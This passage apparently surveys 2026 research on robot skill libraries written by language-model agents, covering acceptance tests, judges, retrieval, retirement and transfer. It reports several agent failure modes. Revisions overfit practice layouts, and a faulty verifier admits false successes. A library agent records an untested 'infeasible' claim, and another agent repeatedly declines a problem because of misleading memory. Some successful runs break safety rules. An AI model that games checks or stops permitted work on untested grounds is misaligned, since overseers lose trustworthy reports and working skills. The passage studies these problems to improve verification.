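Code saved time for every model, but it made a large difference to success only for Sol. Sol had 6 successes with text alone and 11 with no package in 40 trials, a difference that could be chance. For Opus 5, the two packages differed by one trial.

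More experience didn't always improve a package. In a separate test, a second round of updates raised Sol's first-attempt success rate from 58% to 70% but increased Opus 5's time per trial from 20 to 25 minutes. On a real robot, packages raised Astra's success rate over 12 tasks from 86% to 94%, but its success at pulling a string out of a needle fell from 7 in 10 trials to 5 in 10.

Removing code from a finished package is a problem because the agent wrote the text assuming the code would be there. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, avoided this problem in a similar test. In their system, AMP1, a language model watches the scene and directs the robot throughout the task, writing code as it goes. For experiments on learning, they gave the model a folder where it could save anything. It usually kept a file of notes and a file of Python functions.

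The agent practised 42 simulated two-armed tasks for up to 48 episodes each. After every four episodes, it compared successes with failures and revised the folder. One task was to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row. The tile had to be the right way up, which wasn't in the instruction, but the agent worked this out by comparing the final images of a success and a failure. Its success rate on new layouts of this task rose from 10% to 100%.

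Across all tasks, success on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. A typical single run would probably score below 84.1%, because Bagherieh and colleagues ran the practice five times for each task and tested the folder from the run with the most successes. This process can take 240 episodes. When the agent attempted each task only once, in random order, and carried one folder throughout, success reached 57.6%.

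They then limited what the folder could hold, again choosing the best of five practice runs:

| What the agent could use | Limit applied from the start of practice | Limit applied only at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 81.0% | 64.0% |
| Notes only | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| Both | 84.1% | 84.1% |

An agent that knew it could store only code or only notes adapted by putting its notes into code comments, or by describing procedures precisely enough to write the code again later. Success fell sharply only when the researchers removed half of a folder that the agent had written as a whole. This suggests that RoboSkill's test overstates how much a model like Sol depends on stored code. A strong model can manage with either code or notes, but on this evidence the best choice is to let it store both, since code saves it from rewriting a procedure and notes can explain when the procedure applies.

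A weaker model benefits from what a stronger one has stored. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 19.8% after its own practice and 42.7% when using folders written by Opus 5.5. In RoboSkill, packages from four other models raised the first-attempt success rate of Kimi K3, an open model, from 12% to between 42% and 66%.

Ready-made code can also hurt performance. Bagherieh and colleagues offered 13 models human-written routines for grasping and placing. The six weakest models improved by up to 17.6 points, but the four strongest got worse by up to 7.5. If a grasp slipped, the routine retried automatically and reported only whether it had succeeded, so the model couldn't see what had gone wrong. A stored function can hide failures in the same way unless it returns the kind of detail that ASPIRE records in its traces.

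## Deciding whether a new skill enters the library

A mistake in a program that an agent uses once makes one task fail, but other agents may repeat the mistake if it enters a shared library. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a coding agent that failed to grasp a wide, shallow plate on any of its practice seeds. The agent in charge of the library then recorded that the grasp was infeasible and that agents could stop on later tasks with wide rims, although no verifier had tested the claim. In a run with the Skeptic method, the library instead contained a way to pinch a rim, learned on another task, and the robot succeeded with the same plate in 98% of trials. Later agents marked the rim-pinching entry as useful in 23 attempts and misleading in two.

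### How many bad skills a judge lets through

Suppose agents propose 100 skills, of which 30 are good, and a judge is right 77% of the time on good and bad skills alike. The judge accepts about 23 of the good skills and 16 of the 70 bad ones:

share of accepted skills that are bad = (0.70 × 0.23) / (0.70 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.77) = 0.161 / 0.392 ≈ 41%

The share is this high because the judge receives more than twice as many bad skills as good ones. In practice, Agentic Skill Discovery found that 47% of the policies that passed GPT-3.5's generated tests had failed the task.

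The 77% figure comes from *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which tested whether 13 vision-language detectors could tell if a robot had succeeded at a task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures recognised, so guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The five models built to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so newer detectors may do better.

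The worked example assumes that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad skills, which a balanced accuracy of 0.77 doesn't guarantee. Navasardyan and colleagues examined one model's reasoning and found that it tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. A judge that recognises 90% of good skills and 64% of bad ones also has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, but 48% of the skills it accepts would be bad. If those two rates were swapped, the share would be 27%. The example also treats a verdict on one attempt as a verdict on the skill, although a bad skill can succeed by luck.

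The detectors did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but performed close to chance when the outcome depended on contact. None exceeded 0.60 on contact-rich assembly, which includes tasks much like the peg and hole. At 0.60, the same calculation gives a library in which 61% of the skills are bad.

Requiring a skill to pass twice would cut the share of bad skills in the original example from 41% to 17%, if the judge's two errors were independent. It would also lower a good skill's chance of acceptance from 77% to 59%. But if the camera can't see the bottom of the hole, the judge may make the same mistake every time. Combining judges helped little in FailBench, where a majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78 and the best one alone scored 0.76. On assembly, the majority vote scored only 0.55. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome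 raised the best detector's score from 0.773 to 0.797.

### What each kind of test can miss

The survey by Li and colleagues distinguishes six ways of accepting a skill:

| Acceptance test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| One success | A lucky starting position, or code that only repeats one movement |
| Model judge | Failures that the images or text reports don't show |
| Privileged state | Requirements that the programmed check leaves out |
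| Approval by a person | Faults that are hard to see, or that appear only in other conditions |
| Comparison on held-out seeds | Damage to tasks outside the comparison |
| Several criteria | Problems that none of the criteria covers |

Storing a skill after one success takes no extra work, and RoboSkill builds its packages this way. Xie and colleagues made each package on one seed, then tested it on four others to measure its value, not to decide whether to keep it. RATs also extracts functions after one success but labels them "experimental" to warn other agents. It gives the same label to functions it drafts after repeated failures, which may never have worked at all. Both kinds are mainly tested through use in later tasks, and only that use can raise their reliability rating.

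A successful program may also just repeat the movements that worked once. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) guards against this by running a new skill on up to three other demonstrations in which the object is at least five centimetres from its original position. The system rejects the skill if the skill accounts for none of them. It also ignores the coding agent's report of success.

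Voyager uses a model to judge success, while LRLL's success code can read privileged state, such as the exact positions of objects. Exact positions remove doubt about where the objects are, but someone still has to define success correctly. Li and colleagues report that about a quarter of the failed episodes analysed for OpenRUA, another system for robot programs, involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A check can also accept too much, as when a faulty verifier let false successes into the memory of a system called SEAR. A check for success may also ignore harm. In one safety benchmark that the survey covers, 38–56% of successful household runs broke at least one safety rule.

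People can judge skills by standards that no one has programmed. *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (2025) presents LYRA, which turns a user's corrections into reusable Python skills and has a person decide whether to accept each one. This suits preferences such as how neatly a robot should stack blocks, but a person watching from outside may not notice a weak grip, and every new skill takes some of their time. Approval also doesn't ensure that the agent uses a skill in the right place. LYRA succeeded in 93% of trials when it retrieved skills and examples similar to the current task, and in 66% when it filled the prompt with randomly chosen ones. That experiment tested retrieval, so it doesn't measure how much human approval contributed.

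Using several checks can catch different weaknesses in a skill. *OpenGo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog whose new skills first go through a code review of their interfaces, parameters and safety assumptions, and must then work in simulation. The paper measures how quickly the robot responds, but not how many faulty skills the two checks catch. Teach and Grow, another system in the survey, tests a skill in new scenes and also checks its stated scope, recovery behaviour and origin.

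### Comparing a revision with the current version

A held-out comparison tests whether a change improves the robot's performance, which one successful run can't establish. *RoboBridge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this test for written procedures. GPT-5.5 follows a procedure to direct a robot and a vision-language-action model, then proposes additions, replacements or deletions based on what happened. RoboBridge runs the old and new versions of the procedure from the same starting conditions and keeps the new one only if it does better.

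For each LIBERO-PRO task, the researchers used ten seeds to develop revisions, five to validate them and ten others for the final test. They then removed parts of the system and measured success in two suites with changed instructions, with 100 trials per suite:

| Version | Spatial suite | Object suite |
|---|---|---|
| Full RoboBridge | 83% | 94% |
| Without validation | 69% | 63% |
| Can add text but not revise or delete it | 44% | 57% |
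| Without stored skills | 21% | 16% |

In the RoboBridge experiment, removing validation lowered performance by 14 and 31 percentage points, but preventing revision and deletion lowered it even more. An acceptance test therefore can't replace later corrections. Because RoboBridge developed a separate skill for each task, the experiment measures how much bad revisions harm the task they came from, but not how much they harm other tasks.

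*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three language-model agents. The Proposer writes programs and suggests skills, using only information that a real robot would have. The Verifier reads privileged state to diagnose failures, but has to explain them in terms of what the Proposer can observe. The Governor decides whether a skill enters the library after 25 validation trials on seeds that the system didn't use in training.

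In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol built skill libraries from 90 LIBERO tasks, starting with local movements and then adding longer procedures that combine them. The researchers then froze the libraries and had GPT-6 Astra use them on long LIBERO-PRO tasks that hadn't been part of training. Astra succeeded in 2.0% of trials without a library and 56.3% with the full system's library. Its success rate was 43.0% with a library built without the Governor and 39.0% with one built without the Verifier.

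Removing the Governor tests acceptance more directly than removing the Verifier, because the version without the Governor stored updates after only basic automatic checks. But that version also skipped the validation trials, so it used less simulation time. Removing the Verifier took away the diagnosis of failures, which affects both the proposals' quality and the decisions about them. The results come from the recorded training runs, with no measure of how much they would vary if He and colleagues repeated the training.

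One case from a separate development run shows why the Governor examines the content of an entry as well as the robot's success. The robot had to put the left of two black bowls in a tray. Once the robot's program worked, the Proposer submitted four lessons from it, all of which would have entered the library if success were the only requirement. The Governor accepted a rule for finding the leftmost bowl in a fresh image. It rejected two lessons about grasping and placement because they belonged in the library of local movements, which was already frozen. It rejected the fourth because that lesson recommended checking that the object moved with the hand, a test the program had never run.

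The number of trials also matters. A skill that works half the time will typically succeed in 8 to 17 of 25 trials, so a test of this size can miss a modest improvement or accept a change that makes no difference. In an experiment described by Li and colleagues, one agent revised the software around another. When the first agent compared versions on 100 trials per round, held-out success rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds. With five trials per round, it fell to 47%.

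### Revisions that fit only the practice layouts

If a system tests hundreds of revisions on the same few scenes, some will do well by chance or by exploiting a detail of those scenes. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with programs that Claude Opus 5.5 developed for ten simulated tasks. Each task had only eight development layouts, all similar. Revisions repeatedly did better on these layouts but no better, or even worse, on the test layouts.

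The researchers therefore tightened the rules for these tasks. A revision had to do better than the current program on the test layouts without getting worse on a separate set of "robustness" layouts. If the current program already succeeded on every test layout, the revision had to do better on the robustness layouts. When two versions differed by four or fewer successes in 64 episodes, ReSkill ran both at least twice more on the layouts where their results had differed.

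The agents that wrote the revisions couldn't see records from the test layouts, but the agent that chose between versions used the scores from those layouts. The final programs' average success rate of 83.6% includes episodes used to select them, so it probably overstates how well they would do on new layouts. No experiment compared the stricter rule with the looser one, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

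Testing a whole program can prevent a bad change, as it did when ReSkill worked on a task that involved putting tools in their slots. One version of the program succeeded in 33 of 40 trials. The next two changed how the robot lowered a pair of pliers, and success fell to 26 and then 27. ReSkill rejected both, returned to the earlier version and eventually reached 38 of 40. Checking each step separately wouldn't have been enough. Late in development, 24 of the 26 remaining failures had passed the step checks, which missed errors such as a tool lying at an angle in its slot.

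Across all ten tasks, Sun and colleagues could compare success before and after 317 revisions, and only 150 of them (47%) improved it. This is higher than the 30% in the worked example, but a system that accepted every revision would still make many unhelpful changes.

Passing in simulation doesn't guarantee success on a real robot. For eight other tasks, the researchers rebuilt real scenes in simulation, developed programs there and froze them before the physical test. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones, with one or two fewer successes on every task. Of the 18 real failures, six began with perception errors, such as when reflections caused the vision model to make mistakes, and eight with problems in physical interaction, such as a brush losing contact with a block. In the other four, the program moved to the next step too early or too late.

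A revision can also succeed on its own task but harm performance on others. In an example from Li and colleagues' survey, the DynaHarness system extended a routine for putting objects in a microwave to every kind of fixture. The change passed its comparison, but stove tasks had 79 fewer successes in the next full evaluation. Reversing the change restored them. The Recursia system limits such losses on each task. It rejected a revision that raised total successes from 7 to 11 out of 50 because successes on one task fell by two.

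Even a long series of accepted changes may not bring the robot closer to its goal. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) cites a 123-round experiment in which the agent never succeeded at its target task, although the changes it kept had passed three kinds of check, including one on held-out conditions.

### When the test blocks useful skills

A stricter test lets fewer harmful changes through, but it requires more trials to confirm a good one. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, show how this can stop learning altogether. In their example, a robot policy has learned two tasks and is about to learn a third. They accept an update only if they can show with high confidence that it improves performance on the new task by at least 5 percentage points and lowers performance on each old task by no more than 5.

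One test uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average is likely to be from the true value. Even if the update doesn't change the robot's behaviour on an old task at all, the number of paired trials n needed to accept it is

n ≥ 2 ln(2m/α) / ε²

Here m is the number of tasks, ε is the largest permitted loss and α is the permitted chance of error for this update. With m = 3, ε = 0.05 and α ≈ 0.030, the test needs 4,229 pairs of episodes per task, each with one episode from the old policy and one from the new, for a total of 25,374 episodes.

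A more efficient test counts only disagreements, the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. If there are none on an old task, it needs

n ≥ ln(α/4m) / ln(1 − ε)

which gives 117 pairs. The saving is large because the requirement grows roughly with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Showing that the new task has improved can take more trials, and frequent disagreements on old tasks also raise the number.

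Ma and Wu compared the tests on 256 rounds of updates in a simple pushing simulation. At least one acceptable update was available in 233 rounds. The Hoeffding test accepted none, even with 20,000 episodes per round. The paired test accepted 81 with 2,000 episodes and 229 with 20,000, and none of these broke the rules. They then let each method's decisions affect what the robot learned next, with 2,000 episodes available for each test:

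| Method | Final success over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Accept no updates | 31.4% |
| Accept every update trained only on the new task | 28.1% |
| Hoeffding test | 31.4% |
| Paired test | 59.6% |
| Accept every update trained on new and earlier demonstrations | 100.0% |

The best method accepted every proposed update without a test, but it depended on the proposals being good. Training on earlier demonstrations kept the robot from forgetting old tasks, and only 6% of these updates broke the rules, each time by improving the new task too little. If 94 of 100 proposals are good, the judge from the worked example would reject about five of the six bad ones, but also about 22 good ones. When updates were trained only on the new task, nearly all of them broke the rules, and accepting them all left the robot slightly worse than accepting none.

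The simulation involved a single pushing movement, and the robot could store every earlier demonstration. The result shows that an acceptance test can do more harm than good, but not how often this happens with real robots.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot system whose acceptance test required two extra held-out evaluations per round and rejected an average of 22.5% of the candidates that the researchers hadn't deliberately corrupted. The rate ranged from 0% to 50% across seeds, and the researchers didn't determine whether the rejected candidates were better than the versions already in use. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting, for a stated number of trials, both how well a test controls errors and how many useful updates it preserves.

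## Retrieving, revising and removing skills as the library grows

An acceptance test checks a skill only when it enters the library, but the skill can cause problems later. In ASPIRE, success on one stove task fell sharply as the library grew. In a larger library, an agent has more chances to retrieve the wrong entry. Entries may also overlap or contradict one another, and some depend on assumptions about the robot or the room that are no longer true.

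### Finding the right skill among many

Flat retrieval compares the task with the description of every skill in a single list. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports a controlled test of this method with language-model agents, not robots. The agents chose the right skill 96–98% of the time with libraries of 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64 skills, 78% with 128 skills and 64% with 256 skills. If a plan needs four skills and the choices are independent, the chance of getting all four right falls from 72% with 64 skills to 17% with 256 skills.

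According to the survey, the library size at which accuracy drops depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how distinct the skills are. Arranging skills in a hierarchy, or searching a graph of their dependencies, lets a library grow larger before accuracy falls. Poor retrieval also hurts robots' performance, as LYRA showed by replacing retrieved entries with random ones.

Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, present MEMO, a robot system that stores people's corrections, such as "go higher", along with code that worked. Each entry has one label for the action and another for the objects involved. MEMO scores an entry by how closely both labels match the current step:

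score = (λ₁ × action similarity + λ₂ × object similarity) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Suppose the robot has to pour from a can, and the library holds these two entries. The similarities are invented:

| Entry | Action similarity | Object similarity | Score, equal weights | Score, objects weighted three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour from a bottle | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pick up a can | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

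With equal weights, MEMO first retrieves the advice about pouring. If objects are weighted more heavily, it first retrieves advice about picking up cans, which doesn't help the robot pour.

Between tasks, MEMO also groups corrections that have the same labels, and a language model condenses each group into fewer, more general library entries. The model also reads code that succeeded at the same kind of step and drops any correction that conflicts with it. Fifty corrections about opening particular doors might become a few general rules that accompany one function for opening doors.

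To build the library, 20 people gave 224 corrections on 20 simulated tasks. Christie and colleagues then tested the robot on five new tasks without further help, and it succeeded in 78% of trials with clustering and 42% without. The benefit was greatest after about ten hours of feedback, when the library was large. For pouring from a can, removing the clustering cut success from 100% to 40% because the robot retrieved corrections unrelated to pouring. The paper reports five trials per task, but averages of 78% and 42% would require more than 25 trials in total. Either way, the result for the can depends on only a few attempts.

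On a real robot, where people could correct it up to five times per attempt, the difference nearly disappeared. MEMO succeeded in 88% of trials with clustering and 84% without, a difference of one trial in 25. But people gave 1.5 corrections per attempt with clustering and 2.2 without, so the extra corrections probably made up for some of the bad retrievals.

### Rescued and broken episodes

Even skills that help overall can make an agent fail at tasks it could do without them. Li and colleagues describe PRACTICE, a system that stores "skill cards", which are action sequences with preconditions and recovery steps. In 300 simulated household episodes, the agent used the cards to solve 58 that it had failed without them, but failed 32 that it had solved alone, for a net gain of 26 episodes, or 8.7 percentage points.

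With PRACTICE, the library rescued 58 episodes and broke 32, which gives the same average as rescuing 26 and breaking none. Someone whose requests resembled the 32 broken episodes would be better off without the library. If the agent ignored its cards in the episodes they would break, it could keep all 58 rescues and gain 19.3 points.

*HexaShell* (2026), which describes a system for coding agents that control robots, gives an example of a relevant skill doing harm. The system's skill for making toast includes advice against passing slices of bread from one arm to the other. In three cluttered layouts, the agent followed this advice, carried each slice with one arm and lost a slice. Without the skill, it passed the slices between its arms and succeeded. Better retrieval wouldn't have helped, because the skill was for the right task. Either the skill needed a narrower scope, or the agent needed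 to recognise that the advice didn't suit the clutter.

### When a skill's assumptions stop being true

A skill can also stop working as well when the robot or its surroundings change, even if nobody edits the skill. SEAR, a system that Li and colleagues discuss, practised household tasks and wrote programs that succeeded in 94.4% of trials from new starting states. Success fell to 66.0% when the researchers introduced hidden hardware faults. It fell to 9% when they moved the scene camera, because the programs assumed a particular camera position and never checked it.

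ASPIRE's verifier tests an entry only when it enters the library, so it would miss a change like this. Li and colleagues found no robot study that made controlled changes to the camera, the robot or the primitives and then measured what share of a stored code library still worked. Updating stale skills is also hard in ordinary software. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark of 105 software releases, each of which had made some skills out of date. The best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating them.

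### 123 rounds of accepted changes without success

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) fully describes the 123-round experiment cited in *Towards Agentic Robots*. In RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, the robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge and move anything already there to other shelves. The task took about 15 steps, and the two condiments started out of view.

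Coding agents wrote the robot's programs, revised its skills and installed outside models for perception and planning. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol at first and on GPT-6 Astra from round 76. People could repair only the harness, which consisted of the evaluators, the tests, the memory and the description of the robot's controls. A proposed change had to fix a recorded failure and then pass a comparison with the old version in new scenes and on a held-out task.

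Early on, this worked well. After the evaluator reported that the condiments were out of view, the agent requested a model for choosing camera positions, fixed a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot searched for objects it couldn't see.

Over the whole run, the agents made 847 proposals and the tests accepted 57 changes. The robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task and all 256 attempts at a simpler cabinet task. It got an object into a sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but a step of the program had failed in nine of those 14, and most of the successes were accidents in which the object fell in. Wang offers three explanations.

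**The perception models couldn't identify "the top shelf".** One model could find shelves but not tell which was on top, and another marked areas that covered several shelves. The agent tried to compensate with geometric rules, and the skill grew to 3,056 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. The agent tried 27 times to repair the skill for two recorded scenes, but every attempt fixed the same scene and failed on the other. A small vision-language model identified the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried, but the agent turned to such models only after a person suggested it. It then installed several that the robot's skills never called.

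**Learning got stuck on the first steps.** Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception, which comes first in every task. In the later rounds, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step and fewer than 1% got through five. The robot therefore produced little evidence about later skills, and improving them barely affected the result:

gain in task success = P(reaching the step) × gain at that step × P(completing all later steps)

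If a change raises a grasp's success rate from 40% to 80%, but the robot reaches the grasp in only 10% of attempts and completes the remaining steps after 5% of successful grasps, the task's success rate rises by 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.002, or one extra success in 500 attempts. In round 118, a new grasping skill did better in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the next 60 attempts at the three tasks all failed.

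For much of the run, the evaluator wrongly counted any point within 0.85 metres of the arm's base as reachable, so the agent learned to park the robot almost exactly 0.85 metres away, where its grasps failed. The tests were also noisy. When Wang reran 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had given different results, 16 of the differences didn't recur. This is a reason for caution with counts such as PRACTICE's, since some rescued and broken episodes may change again on another run.

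The memory also misled the agent. The harness recorded 88 proposals as failed code changes when they actually contained requests for new models. The agent later declined to work on one problem 15 times because its history showed that it had already made the request. Wang recommends recording whether the system tested and rejected an idea, couldn't test it, or never ran it. Conclusions should also expire when the evaluator that produced them changes.

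People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for each of the agent's accepted changes. Wang concludes that the number of accepted changes measures activity rather than progress.

This is one author's report on a single run of one system, in one kitchen layout, with no comparison runs. The language models, the tests and the harness all changed during the run, so it's unclear how much each problem contributed. The 486 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the robot kept attempting the task in the same four scenes, and for 13 rounds the fridge and cabinet results were identical. Still, the records show specific faults, such as the wrong reachability test, that could mislead any agent.

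### Merging and removing skills

Many skill libraries only grow. Li and colleagues note that Voyager and ASPIRE have no step for removing skills, and that LRLL drops stored examples but keeps every function. RoboBridge did much worse when it could only add text. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports similar evidence from AutoRefine, a language-model agent tested on travel planning. Without regular merging and removal, its library grew 4.5 times as large, the share of skills in use fell from 71% to 8%, and success fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

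*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) stores robot skills in a form that makes such changes easier. Each "skill block" records the change it should bring about, when it applies, what strategy it uses, how to find the relevant objects, which controllers can run it, how to test the outcome and how to recover. According to Li and colleagues, the system can narrow, merge, replace or retire blocks.

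If one block picks up bowls and another picks up cups, and both use the same strategy and outcome test, the system could merge them into a block that covers both objects. It could narrow the merged block's scope if the block kept failing on shallow bowls, or retire it if a better block covered every case. Nie and colleagues keep records of failures and repairs in a separate memory, so the system can remove a block without losing what it learned from using it. The complete system averaged 99.9% on four LIBERO suites, but this score doesn't measure how much merging or retirement contributed.

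Simple rules for merging and removing skills are easy to automate. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, the system merges a new skill with its nearest neighbour if the similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.8. It deletes any skill the agent hasn't selected for five rounds in a row. For a robot, the first rule might merge the skills for opening a drawer and opening a microwave, although they need different movements, and the second would delete a skill for a rare emergency.

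A system can instead compare results with and without each skill, but this is misleading when skills overlap. If two skills open drawers equally well, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem useless, but removing both leaves the robot unable to open drawers. The system therefore has to repeat the comparison after each removal.

A skill may also stop helping because the model has learned to do without it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows three skills in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The system removed one as harmful after its estimated usefulness fell below zero. It retired another after the model's mastery of the task rose from 0.5 to 0.97 while the skill's usefulness stayed at zero. It kept the third, which was still slightly useful after 310 comparisons.

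Even an accurate measure of success can make a necessary part of a skill look unnecessary. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) argues that tests can't show a condition is unnecessary unless they vary it. For example, a skill might tell a robot to hand over medicine only to its owner. If the owner makes the request in every test, deleting that condition won't affect the success rate, but the robot may later give the medicine to someone else.

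### How a bad judge keeps a useless skill

Removal based on success also depends on the judge. Ratchet, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, comes with an analysis of when this breaks down. Suppose a skill never works, but the judge mistakenly passes a share q of its failures. The skill stays in the library if

q ≥ (1 − τ) / 2

where τ is the margin for removal. One scoring rule that gives this result adds 1 point for each pass, subtracts 1 for each failure, and removes a skill when its average falls below −τ. The useless skill's average is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is at least −τ when q satisfies the condition.

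With τ = 0.2, the limit is 40%. If the judge passes 45% of failed attempts, then out of 1,000 failed attempts it passes about 450 and rejects 550, for an average of −0.10. This is above the threshold of −0.20, so the skill stays. More attempts don't help, because they only make the estimate of −0.10 more precise.

Real judges can be this inaccurate, since no detector in FailBench had a balanced accuracy above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly. A judge that classifies 60% of successes and 60% of failures correctly passes 40% of failures, which is exactly the limit. Setting τ to zero would raise the limit to 50%, but the system would also remove any working skill that the judge passed slightly less than half the time.

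### Updating skills stored in a network

Revising a skill can break whatever depends on it. Suppose a high-level policy has learned to call skill 7, which opens a cabinet door fully. If further training changes skill 7 so that it opens the door only halfway, the next step may fail even though the high-level policy hasn't changed. Systems such as *LOTUS*, which updates old skills and adds new ones as it learns from demonstrations, have to manage this risk.

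Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Compatible Skill Incremental Learning via Lazy Learning Interface*, address it with SIL-C, an interface between the high-level policy and the skills. It retrieves skills by the robot's state instead of by description:

1. The high-level policy chooses a skill.
2. The interface compares the current state with demonstrations of the task and predicts the next subgoal.
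3. It checks whether this subgoal resembles those in the chosen skill's training data.
4. If not, it finds skills whose training data do contain similar subgoals, and picks the one whose starting states are closest to the current state. If there are none, it keeps the original choice.

The check in step 3 measures distance relative to the spread of the training data. Suppose a skill's demonstrations ended with a drawer open by 30 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A subgoal of 40 centimetres is five standard deviations from that average. If this were the only measurement, the limit would be about 2.6 standard deviations, so the interface would look for another skill.

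Lee and colleagues tested SIL-C in two simulators, adding skills in four phases. They kept the high-level policies from the first phase, without retraining them, and measured how well these policies worked with the later skills. The policies' average reward rose by 18.6 to 42.5 percentage points with SIL-C, depending on the scenario, but stayed about the same or fell with the other methods.

Another approach is to never change a skill once the robot has learned it. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* gives each skill its own network, called an expert, and freezes it after training. The system adds an expert only after existing ones fail. In one test, the library had no skill for opening a drawer, so the language model first tried the experts for opening a door and for reaching. Both failed, and the system then trained a new expert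 and added it to the library.

A new expert has small connections to the old experts' networks, which let it use what they learned. Each connection has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts, so the new expert can draw on a useful skill and nearly shut out an irrelevant one. On 12 simulated tasks, learned one after another, this method averaged 97.8% success. Training a separate policy from scratch for each task averaged 90.3%, and an older design with larger connections and no gates averaged 77.4%. On a real robot, the system completed a fixed six-step sequence in four of five trials.

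Freezing old experts prevents forgetting, but it also keeps the system from correcting their mistakes. Removing an expert is difficult too, because later ones may depend on it. In the real robot's expert for closing a box, 80% of the measured signal came from earlier experts. Deleting one of those could damage the box-closing skill even if the robot never used the deleted skill on its own.

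## Carrying a library to another task, robot or model

A laboratory that replaces its robot arm or switches to a newer language model would like to keep the skills it already has. A stored skill can raise the success rate in the new setting, reduce the resources needed to reach the same rate, or both. Lu and colleagues found that ASPIRE's simulated repairs reduced the resources needed for the real robot's bowl task but did not raise its success rate. In LEAGUE's MakeCoffee experiment, the old skills mainly shortened training.

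### Rewriting only the code that depends on the robot

Suppose a program moves a block with a two-fingered gripper, and the new robot has a vacuum gripper. The order of the steps can stay the same, but the new robot has no function called open_gripper. To release the block, it has to call deactivate_vacuum. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, present RECENT, a system that finds such lines and leaves the rest of the skill alone:

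1. A large language model writes each skill in advance. The skill enters the library only if it works on a common robot arm, the Franka Panda.
2. A database lists what each robot can do, with the preconditions and effects of its primitives. If two primitives have equivalent effects under compatible preconditions, the database records one as a substitute for the other.
3. For a new robot, RECENT compares the skill's requirements with the database and marks the lines that don't fit. A small language model reads the code before and after each marked line and writes a replacement, with the recorded substitute as a hint.
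4. Some problems appear only during the task, such as an unstable grasp. RECENT adds checks for these, and if one fails, the small model rewrites code that the robot hasn't reached yet.

Choi and colleagues tested this in simulation. They moved skills from the Panda to two other arms, and from its gripper to two others, one of them a vacuum gripper. Every method in the table received the same original skills:

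| Method | Language model | Success, other arms | Success, other grippers | New code, as a share of the skill's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECENT | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 73.0% | 82.5% | 3–8% |
| RepairAgent, a program-repair method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.0% | 52.2% | 54–56% |
| *Code as Policies* | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.0% | 22.0% | 79–102% |
| *Code as Policies* | GPT-5.2-Codex | 67.5% | 74.9% | 42–84% |

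In another test, RECENT still identified the lines that didn't fit, but the small model rewrote the whole skill each time. Success fell from 83.33% to 26.67%, probably because the model could break working steps with every full rewrite. The database also matters, as success was 58.33% when RECENT chose substitutes by the similarity of their names. The name open_gripper gives no hint that deactivate_vacuum can replace it.

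The case for small edits is weaker with a strong model. Without the database, GPT-5.2-Codex came within eight points of RECENT in both settings. RECENT also can't help if the new robot has no primitive with the right effect. The robot must then learn a new skill.

*Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) avoids editing skills for each robot by putting the robot-specific details in an adapter. A skill calls one function to set the gripper. The adapter turns that call into repeated open or close commands for one simulated robot and into a target opening for another. In both cases the skill receives the gripper's measured state, so it can test for success in the same way.

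### Carrying a description, or a place to practise

In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, the portable part is a written description of the task, called a Task Memory. It lists the role of each object, the order of the steps, and grasps defined relative to parts of an object, such as the midpoint of a handle. An automatic check rejects any memory that contains coordinates from a particular scene.

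The system, RoboScript, wrote these memories after one demonstration of each task and practice on a simulated two-armed robot, ALOHA. An adapter then changed the coordinate conventions, arm geometry and gripper settings to suit a real two-armed PiPER robot with different joints. Without further practice, the PiPER pressed a bell in 10 of 10 trials, lifted a roller with both arms in 7, moved a playing card in 7 and stacked two bowls in 6. It followed a sequence planned in advance and couldn't replan when something went wrong. Most failures came from a misaligned gripper or errors in the depth camera.

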